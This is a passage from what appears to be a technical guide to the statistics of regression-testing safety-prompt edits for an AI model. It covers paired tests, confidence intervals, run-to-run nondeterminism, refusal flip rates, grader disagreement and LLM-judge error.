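Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed a small repair: add one to the gains, one to the losses and two to the number of items, then proceed as before. The center and standard error become:

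d = (b − c)/(n + 2)

SE = √( [(b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − d²] / (n + 2) )

For the example, d is 3/42, or 7.1 points. The standard error is √((9/42 − 0.0051)/42), also 7.1 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 13.8. The 95% interval therefore runs from −6.7 to +21.0 points, so the edit may have made the prompt somewhat worse or much better. If the two prompts had given identical results on all 40 items, the interval would still run from −6.6 to +6.6 points, so even that result would not show that the prompts are equivalent.

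The interval and the mid-p test usually agree. With 40 items, for example, five gains and no losses is just significant by both methods, while four gains and no losses is not. The two methods can disagree in borderline cases. A team that wants to rule this out could use Tango's score interval, which always matches the large-sample McNemar test, according to the guide *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*. Tango's interval takes more work to compute by hand.

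### How well the methods work on small suites

With 500 items, the choice of test for paired pass/fail data hardly matters. Kotawala compared five: the exact, mid-p, large-sample and continuity-corrected McNemar tests, and a paired bootstrap. He simulated 1,500 comparisons on 500 items for each of five combinations of pass rate (from 50% to 90%) and correlation. All five tests had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. When he set the true difference to give a theoretical detection rate of 80%, the median detection rate was 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests and 79% for the other three.

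With a few dozen items, it does. Fagerland and colleagues calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, listing every possible outcome rather than simulating. These are the rates for 35 to 60 pairs:

| Test | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large-sample McNemar | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Continuity-corrected | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Exact | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Mid-p | 3.7% | 4.7% |

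The mid-p test's false positive rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, although this isn't mathematically guaranteed. Because the exact test is more conservative, it needed more pairs to detect a 25-point difference 80% of the time, an average of 49 compared with 43 for the mid-p test. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact or continuity-corrected test. That seems a little too strict for the exact test, which a team can explain to anyone who understands coin tosses, but mid-p is the better default.

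Arawjo reached the same recommendation from simulations designed to resemble AI evaluations. Averaged over his artificial cases, the exact test had a false-positive rate of 1.0% and a detection rate of 28%, compared with 1.9% and 33% for mid-p. Mid-p's false-positive rate reached 7.7% in its worst case, but some of the excess over 5% is probably simulation noise. Each case had only 300 trials, and the exact test, whose true rate can't exceed 5%, also reached 5.3% in one of them.

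He also tested intervals for the difference, again with 300 trials per case. The cases included very lopsided ones, in which nearly all the changes favored one side. This is how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference:

| Interval | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 1.0% |
| May-Johnson, adjusted | 97.4% | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 80.0% |
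| Bayesian, paired | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommended the Bayesian method for small tests. The adjusted May-Johnson interval, a relative of the Wald interval, was about 18% narrower on average than Bonett-Price. Arawjo rejected it only because of its worst case and chose Bonett-Price, accepting intervals that are somewhat too wide on the smallest suites. The bootstrap did better on samples from real benchmark results, with 83% coverage at 15 items and 95% at 80. It also worked well as a test in Kotawala's simulations, but those had 500 items.

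Even on large benchmarks, whether a result near the 0.05 threshold counts as significant can depend on the test used. Kotawala found two models that disagreed on 544 of 10,042 questions, split 295 to 249. The mid-p value is 0.049 and the exact p-value is 0.054. A team's decision to accept an edit shouldn't depend on which of these two values it uses.

### Graded scores

Some teams grade responses on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Turning the grades into passes and failures discards information, so it is better to test the differences directly. Three tests are common:

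- **The paired t-test** divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a t distribution, which allows for having estimated the standard error from few items. It fits when the average is what matters and no single item dominates it.
- **The Wilcoxon signed-rank test** drops the zeros, ranks the remaining differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. It suits scales whose steps aren't equal, since one huge difference counts only as the highest rank.
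- **The permutation test** flips the signs of the differences at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the average comes out at least as far from zero as the real one. It fits when the average matters but the t-test's approximation is doubtful.

Suppose a judge grades the answers to the 15 benign requests. Under the new prompt, six answers improve by one point, one drops by three and eight stay the same, so the average rises by 0.2. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.46, the Wilcoxon test 0.36 and the permutation test 0.67. A test that counts only the direction of each change, as McNemar's does, gives 0.125. The results differ largely because the tests give different weight to the one drop. If a fall from 5 to 2 means the assistant refused to answer a customer's reasonable question, the team should prefer a test that gives the drop its full weight.

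All three tests kept false positives under control in Arawjo's simulations. On five-point ratings, the average false positive rates were 4.7% for the t-test, 4.1% for Wilcoxon and 2.7% for the permutation test, and the detection rates were 49%, 47% and 43%. He recommends Wilcoxon, partly because it is familiar and slightly cautious on small samples. The differences are small enough that the choice of test should depend on what the scale means. For pass/fail data, the permutation test and the exact McNemar test are the same test.

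### Separate tests for harmful and benign items

Comparing two prompts on the same items is similar to comparing two diagnostic tests on the same patients. A diagnostic test can miss sick people or raise false alarms about healthy ones, and *Compbdt*, a program for comparing such tests, treats these two error rates separately. Researchers have traditionally compared each rate with its own paired test, such as McNemar's. The same approach works for harmful compliance and over-refusal.

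Pooling harmful and benign requests can completely hide a large change. An edit might make the model refuse more of everything, so that it newly refuses six harmful requests and six benign ones. In the pooled data, the six gains and six losses cancel, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. Tested separately, each group has six changes in one direction and an exact p-value of 0.031. This pattern is plausible, given Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that safety prompts mostly shift how readily a model refuses.

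In the running example, suppose again that all five gains are harmful requests and both losses are benign:

| Items | Gains | Losses | Exact p | Mid-p | Bonett-Price interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 harmful | 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.6 to +36.4 points |
| 15 benign | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −34.1 to +10.6 points |
| All 40 | 5 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.29 | −6.7 to +21.0 points |

There is now some evidence that the new prompt refuses more harmful requests, which the pooled result concealed. But running two tests raises the chance of a false positive, so a mid-p value of 0.03 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. The difference on benign requests isn't significant, but that isn't reassuring, because the interval includes the possibility that the new prompt turns away an extra third of legitimate customers.

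## Variation between runs of the same prompt

A paired test treats each item's result as fixed. But if the team reran the old prompt, a few of the 40 results would probably change, so some of the seven changes in the example may come from run-to-run noise rather than the edit. This kind of noise is the easiest to measure because another run needs no new items.

### Why identical requests get different answers

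A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token. The software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A lower temperature favors the most likely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has an 80% chance of starting its reply with a refusal and a 20% chance of starting to help. At temperature 0.5, those chances become 94% and 6%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model should refuse every time.

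Outputs can vary even at temperature zero. Anthropic's developer documentation warns that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic". Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When traffic changes, the rounding changes slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

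The company asked a large open-weight model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Those routines took 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test with a smaller model.

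A team that runs its own open-weight model can use this fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a popular serving program. Outputs can also change with the number of chips that share the model, which *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* calls an open problem. Customers of a hosted model usually can't apply the fix or choose the number of chips.

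Perfect repeatability would help less than it seems to. Two runs of the old prompt would always agree, but even a trivial rewording could change the result on a borderline item. That change would look like an effect of the edit's meaning but would be closer to random variation.

### Tools, time limits and hardware

An assistant that looks up orders or issues refunds can also fail because a tool times out or a machine runs out of memory. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the coding-agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model under six sets of resource limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended memory and processing power to no cap. Compared with strict enforcement, removing the cap cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5% and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

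Most of that rise came above three times the recommended resources, where the model could use approaches that needed more memory, which made the test easier. Up to that point, errors fell but the success rate barely moved, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times vary too, but it hasn't measured this formally.

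Crashes can inflate the pass rate of a safety suite. A coding agent that crashes fails its task, but an assistant that crashes hasn't complied with a harmful request, so a poorly written pass rule would count the crash as a refusal. Teams should therefore record errors and timeouts separately and rerun those items.

A slow server can also affect many items in the same run, and averaging over items doesn't remove a shared error. If the team runs the old prompt on a quiet morning and the new one on a busy afternoon, the difference in scores includes the effect of server traffic. Alternating the two prompts item by item avoids most of this problem. Anthropic advises running public coding benchmarks at several times and on several days.

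### Splitting the variance

Let pᵢ be the probability that item i passes on any one run. Some items have a pᵢ of 1, some 0 and some in between. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single pass/fail score into two parts:

Var(score) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part, which reflects differences in difficulty between items, is item-sampling noise. The second is run-to-run noise. With n items and K runs of each, the standard error of the pass rate is:

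SE = √( [Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K] / n )

Only the second part shrinks as K grows. Miller works through a case in which pᵢ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is then 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6, and the variance of pᵢ is 1/12, so run-to-run noise makes up two thirds of the total. Running every item K times multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two runs per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

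A regression suite usually has fewer borderline items than that. Suppose the team reruns the old prompt many times and finds that 26 of the 40 items always pass, four always fail and ten pass 80% of the time. The average is 26 + 8 = 34 passes, the same as in the original run. Run-to-run noise contributes 10 × 0.16/40 = 0.04 to a total variance of 0.1275, which is a little under a third.

Suppose also that the new prompt always passes 29 items, always fails one, and passes each of the same ten items 80% of the time. It averages 37 passes, and the only real change is that three persistent failures now pass. A single run of each prompt would show 4.6 gains and 1.6 losses on average, close to the five gains and two losses the team saw. The two losses, and two of the five gains, could easily be run-to-run noise.

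These are the standard errors for this case, in percentage points:

| Runs per item | Old prompt's pass rate | Difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| No limit | 4.7 | 4.2 |

Extra runs improve the estimate of a paired difference more than the estimate of a single score, because pairing has already removed most of the item-sampling noise. Most of the benefit comes from the first five runs.

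Even if unlimited runs made it certain that the edit fixed three of these 40 requests and broke none, McNemar's exact test would still give a p-value of 0.25. The team would need to test more requests to show that the edit helps beyond these 40.

### Why a lower temperature is not a fix

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run noise, unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, probabilities above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so all of the run-to-run noise becomes item-sampling noise, which repeated runs can't reduce.

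In his second example, the probabilities lie between 1/3 and 1. At temperature zero, the average score rises from 67% to 75%, and the variance between questions increases about fivefold. So lowering the temperature can also bias the score.

Bias is the bigger worry for a safety prompt, so the right temperature for testing is the one the product uses. If the ten unstable items in the suite behaved like Miller's questions, all of them would pass at temperature zero, and the old prompt would score 36 on every run. But if the product runs at temperature 1, its users would get the wrong response to those ten requests one time in five.

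Some models no longer let developers change the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets a temperature other than the default. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a similar error for any temperature other than 1.

### How much of the noise in a comparison comes from reruns

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how large the two kinds of noise are on real tests, which Miller had not done. He compared models in pairs, using millions of answers and more than 100,000 pairs. Where he had several answers per question, he split the variance of each paired difference into "prediction noise" (run-to-run noise) and "data noise" (item-sampling noise). For the math test MATH500, he had about 1,000 answers per question from each model.

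Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two models that Wang followed through training from a common starting point, it was about a sixth on a set of 500 coding tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error in that comparison to about 24% of its original size.

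Wang's illustration uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a typical pair of models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

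Pairing or averaging alone helps only modestly, because each leaves the noise that the other reduces. Together they let an evaluator detect differences about a third as large or smaller.

The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature, and the shift Miller warned about appears on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

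All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and he notes that the pattern may not hold elsewhere. It could hold or fail for safety prompts. Two wordings on one model are at least as similar as two models from the same starting point, which should keep data noise low. But most requests in a mature suite get the same response every time, which keeps prediction noise low too. An edit aimed at one type of request may also affect those items a lot and the rest hardly at all. A team can check whether the pattern holds by running its own suite several times.

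### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured this kind of noise in refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, without a system prompt. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

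Larsen counts a request as flipping if at least one of its answers gets a different label from the others. Over all 20 answers, between 18% and 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. But that figure mixes random variation with the effect of changing the temperature. The flip rates within each temperature, from five answers per request, are more relevant to a team with fixed settings:

| Temperature | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
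|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 12.6% |

By this definition, adding more answers can raise a flip rate but never lower it, so rates from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Many flips are between refusal and partial compliance. With just two labels, the average flip rate over all 20 answers falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Some flips at temperature zero come from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical text.

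The wording of answers varied far more than the decision to refuse. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of requests, yet more than 90% of requests kept the same label.

Larsen also measured how often a single answer agrees with the majority label from repeated answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model he checked this way, agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero, 90.3% at temperature 1, and 92.5% with all temperatures pooled. These figures slightly overstate the reliability of single runs, because the single answer is one of the five or 20 that determine the majority. The majority label is also a lenient standard for safety, since a model that complies with a harmful request two times in five still counts as refusing it.

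Instability was concentrated in certain topics. Llama's labels were unstable (less than 80% agreement across the 20 answers) for 89% of requests about copyrighted material and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. So a team can't assume that an average flip rate applies to its own suite. Still, Larsen's results suggest that the invented example is realistic. If ten of the 40 items each have an 80% pass rate, the flip rate over five runs would be about 17%, and Larsen's average at temperature 1 was 19.4%. Because the suite has only two labels, ten unstable items may be slightly too many.

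Evidence on newer and larger models is less direct. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure payoff and a gamble, repeating each choice 50 times at temperature 1. They then estimated the sure payoff at which each model switches between the two options. For a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 game tokens, the standard deviation of that estimate was 0.03 tokens or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 0.03 for Grok 4.6, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four, although the paper calls it the most stable. Newer and larger OpenAI models generally varied less than older and smaller ones.

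Refusals may not have become as steady. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are stable on these gambles because they calculate the expected payoff, and a borderline request has no such formula. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that, for systems with intact safety behavior, the safety score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run score on a scale of 0 to 100. Nine-run scores came within 0.9 points, partly because the nine runs were drawn from the same ten.

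### Testing a prompt against itself

The simplest way to check a gain of three items is to run the old prompt twice and see how much the score changes. Suppose again that ten of the 40 items pass 80% of the time and the rest never vary. Each unstable item has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per run, so the difference between two runs has a variance of 2 × 10 × 0.16 = 3.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.8 items. Two runs of the same prompt would differ by three or more items about 16% of the time, so a gain of three is within the ordinary range of variation between runs.

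When two runs use the same prompt, the variance of the difference in their number of passes equals the expected number of items whose result changes, in this case 3.2. A team that runs the old prompt twice and sees four items change can therefore estimate the standard deviation as √4, or two items. That estimate is rough, and a few more runs improve it. An item that passes x times in K runs adds 2x(K − x)/(K(K − 1)) to the estimated variance, so an item that passes four times out of five adds 0.4.

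Working item by item like this gives a much more stable estimate than taking the standard deviation of the total scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 coin-toss items and five runs, the variance estimate from the totals was about 500 times as variable as the one from the items.

In the example, the edit probably did affect the model's behavior, even though a net gain of three is unremarkable. Seven items changed between the old prompt and the new one, while two runs of the old prompt would differ on about three items, and on seven or more only 1.5% of the time. The repeated runs also suggest that the edit had an effect. The old prompt always fails four items, and only one item failed under both prompts, so the new prompt must have passed at least three of those four.

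This doesn't contradict the p-value of 0.29 from the mid-p test. The same-prompt comparison tests whether the edit changed the responses to these 40 requests, while McNemar's test tests whether the new prompt is better on requests of this kind in general. An edit can easily change these responses without making the prompt better in general.

The two runs of the old prompt should be as far apart in time as the runs the team normally compares. Two runs in the same quiet hour will not show the variation due to traffic and hardware. If the runs are weeks apart, the provider may have changed the model in the meantime, which could also make the results differ.

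### Analyzing repeated runs

The 200 responses from five runs of 40 items aren't 200 independent observations. The correct method is to average the five results for each item and calculate the standard error from the 40 averages, which lie between 0 and 1. For the old prompt, this gives a standard error of about 4.9 points. Treating the 200 responses as separate items would give 2.5 points, and an interval about half as wide as it should be. Miller also objects to pooling because several answers to one question aren't independent draws from the population of questions.

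A simple, slightly conservative way to get a confidence interval is to put the average number of passes into Wilson's formula with n = 40. The interval will be somewhat too wide because it ignores the precision gained from the extra runs, but it is safer than a Wald interval, which remains unreliable when most items always pass.

To compare two prompts, the team subtracts each item's average under the old prompt from its average under the new one. These differences can be fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies, but the paired t-test and the permutation test still work. Turning each set of five results into a majority vote to keep using McNemar's test would be a mistake, because an item that fell from five passes to three would count as unchanged.

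Per-item averages vary more than the true pass probabilities do, because an average of five runs still contains a fifth of the run-to-run variance. Two identical prompts, for example, would appear to differ on some items by chance. To measure the real variation between items, a team needs to estimate the run-to-run variance within each item, divide it by the number of runs, K, and subtract the result from the variance of the averages. This correction matters most for paired differences, whose true item-sampling noise is small. On MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that omitting it caused an error of about 70% in the estimate, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

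Averaging enough runs can make a tiny difference statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough answers, it becomes certain that the second is better, but whether a one-point difference matters is a separate judgment.

### Average pass rate and passing every time

The old prompt's average pass rate stays at 85% however many times the team runs it, but the number of items that pass every run falls as runs are added. An item with an 80% pass rate has a 33% chance of passing five times in a row and an 11% chance of passing ten times. So of the 40 items, about 29 would pass all five runs, 27 would pass all ten, and only the 26 stable ones would pass indefinitely. A team that reports how many items pass every run has to state the number of runs and use the same number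 for both prompts.

The average score can stay steady between runs even when many individual items change result. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated an evaluation of a coding agent five times with identical settings. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, but half of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the other 16, 15 passed in all five runs and one failed in all five.

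Which measure to use depends on how much harm an occasional failure does. For benign requests the average is usually enough, since a customer who gets an unnecessary refusal can ask again. For harmful requests, asking again gives the user more chances to get a harmful answer. If a model complies one time in five, somebody who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting one. Among the 454 combinations of model and request that produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers, Larsen found that the median combination needed an average of two attempts.

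Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, recommends sampling the same prompt many times to estimate the probability that a response fails. Models that scored similarly after a few samples turned out to have quite different failure rates. The method treats responses as independent, which he describes as an approximation because shared server conditions can make failures occur together.

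Five runs are far too few to show that an item is safe. If an item passes all five, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 45%, and after 20 passes in 20 runs, it is 14%. Running every item hundreds of times is impractical, but a team can do so for the few requests where a single harmful answer would be serious.

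## Labeler disagreement and judge error

Rerunning a suite doesn't expose a grading mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge passes a refusal that still contains half of the harmful answer, it will probably do so in all five runs, and the pass rate will be stable but wrong. Replacing the judge with people solves only part of the problem, because people often disagree about whether a response is safe.

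### Why graders disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement over safety labels:

- **Operational failure** is a mistake in doing the task. A grader might mark a response unsafe because the request was shocking, when the job was to grade only the response. Training and spot checks reduce these mistakes.
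- **Policy ambiguity** comes from a rule that people can read in more than one way. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a response may quote such language for educational purposes. Clearer wording helps here.
- **Value pluralism** means that graders hold different views of what is harmful. Somebody then has to decide whose standard the product will follow.

Suppose a customer asks an electronics shop's assistant how to remove a swollen phone battery, and the test item requires the assistant to withhold "dangerous instructions". A grader who fails a response that only recommends a repair shop has probably misread it. If the response says to move the phone outdoors and not to puncture the battery, two careful graders may disagree about whether that counts as instructions, so the rule needs clarifying. If the response explains the whole repair, one grader may think adults are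 entitled to the information while another thinks no shop should give it.

The categories overlap, since rewriting an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values. Still, a team should look for the cause of a disagreement before settling it by majority vote, because a 2–1 vote produces the same label whether the dissenting grader was careless, read the rule differently or objected to it.

### Cohen's kappa

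Suppose two people independently grade the new prompt's 40 responses:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 35 | 2 | 37 |
| First grader fails | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

They agree on 37 responses, or 92.5%. But both graders pass nearly everything, so they would agree on most responses even if they assigned their passes at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

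κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a response. In the example, pₑ is 0.925 × 0.9 + 0.075 × 0.1 = 0.84, so kappa is 0.085/0.16, or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rules of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two graders.

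These thresholds work badly for a regression suite. If about half of the responses were failures, the same 37 agreements would give a kappa of about 0.85. If each grader marked only one response as a failure, and they chose different ones, they would agree on 95% of the suite but kappa would be slightly negative. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this paradox of high agreement and low kappa. It also occurs in data from *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark for which two annotators labeled 1,440 responses. They agreed more often on whether the model had refused (90.8%) than on whether the response was safe (85.8%), yet kappa was lower for refusal (0.67 against 0.71).

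Kappa is also imprecise on small samples. A rough standard error is √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n)/(1 − pₑ), which comes to 0.26 in the example, so the true value could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The full table of counts is more informative. It shows that of the five responses that at least one grader failed, both failed only two, so the graders agreed poorly on the responses that matter most.

### How much people disagree about safety

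Whether a model refused seems easier to grade than whether its response was safe. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model judges with human labels on 185 responses. Both judges agreed with the human labels more closely on refusal than on unsafe help. The two annotators for *SalamahBench* also agreed with each other more often about refusal.

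For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten people labeled each sampled item with the relevant safety rule in front of them. Their labels matched the dataset's model-generated labels 88.1% of the time for plain requests and 72.6% for responses. Some mismatches are errors in the dataset rather than disagreements between people. A regression suite consists of graded responses, and the gap suggests that responses are harder to grade than requests.

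Borderline content causes the most disagreement. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm cases. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings. But raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation, while features of the prompts explained 27%, so a team can't predict much about a grader's ratings from a demographic form.

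Expert labelers can disagree too. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses to mental health prompts on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model wrote them. They had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute practice session. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about suicidal thoughts than on those about attention deficit disorder.

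Much of this disagreement was systematic. On a scale for how clearly the assistant stated its limits, one psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and another gave 163 of those a 2. The stricter psychiatrist said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. A more specific rule could have made their scores agree, but someone would still have had to choose the standard.

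*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on a similar subject. Six clinicians graded 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each, using a 30-item form about specific behaviors, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about safety. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 75% of cases. A judge using the same form agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. The concrete form probably helped a lot. But these clinicians all worked for one company, while Jafari and colleagues had chosen psychiatrists with different outlooks, so the choice of graders may explain part of the difference.

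Labelers' agreement in one study may not hold in the next. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) collected safety labels on 990 chatbot conversations from 96 raters and found that the raters' consistency differed between two replications. In Jafari and colleagues' data, disagreement also depended on which model wrote the response. A new safety prompt changes how responses read, so it may change how often graders disagree about them.

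### How judge error distorts a pass rate

Suppose for now that every response has a correct grade, and call a response good if it deserves to pass and bad if it doesn't. A judge's sensitivity, s₁, is the probability that it passes a good response. Its specificity, s₀, is the probability that it fails a bad one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use these two numbers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) to work out what a judge's pass rate measures.

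Let θ be the true pass rate. The judge correctly passes a share θs₁ of all responses and wrongly passes a share (1 − θ)(1 − s₀). Adding these gives the pass rate that the team sees:

p = θs₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − s₀) = (1 − s₀) + (s₁ + s₀ − 1)θ

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will, on average, report a true pass rate of 85% as 78%. Most responses in a regression suite are good, so wrong fails usually outnumber wrong passes and the measured rate is too low. When the true rate is low, the measured rate is too high. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the two kinds of error cancel at a true pass rate of 75%.

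To compare two prompts, write the equation once for each and subtract. If the judge has the same error rates on both, the constant cancels:

p(new) − p(old) = (s₁ + s₀ − 1) × (θ(new) − θ(old))

The factor s₁ + s₀ − 1 is Youden's index, J. When sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, J is 0.8, so the measured difference is 80% of the true difference. If the true rates are 85% and 92.5%, the measured rates are 78% and 84%, and a real gain of 7.5 points is measured as 6. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, so it can't show any difference.

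Random grading errors also create discordant items. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of misgrading each response, two good responses to the same item get different grades 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the example's five gains and two losses are all real, this judge would produce about 12 discordant items on average instead of seven, and an average net gain of 2.4 instead of 3. In practice, a judge tends to make the same mistake on two similar responses, so its errors are often related and produce fewer false changes.

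### When judge error depends on the prompt

Equal error rates make a real difference look smaller, but unequal ones can create a difference from nothing. Suppose the true pass rate is 85% under both prompts, and the judge passes 10% of bad responses under both. Under the old wording, the assistant refuses at length and discusses the topic, and the judge mistakes some of this for compliance, so it wrongly fails 10% of good responses. Under the new wording the refusals are short and plain, and it wrongly fails only 2%. The measured pass rates are:

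- Old prompt: 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78.0%
- New prompt: 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 84.8%

The apparent gain is 6.8 points, although the new prompt is no better. On a suite of 40 items that is 2.7 items, close to the gain of three in the running example. With 4,000 items the false gain would still be 6.8 points, and it would be highly statistically significant.

An apology at the start of a response can sway a safety judge. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 models as judges. They paired each response with a copy that added an opening apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, but kept all the original text, including any harmful parts. A judge should rate the two as equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy almost every time, and most of the other judges also tended to prefer it, although one strongly preferred the original.

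The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's responses still changed its win rate by 10 points or more for five of the 11 judges. Judges that agreed better with people weren't necessarily less affected by it, and using a panel of judges reduced the effect but didn't remove it. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier and graded pairs rather than single responses, so a current pass/fail judge may do better. A team can check its own judge by adding an apology to a few bad responses and seeing whether any grades change.

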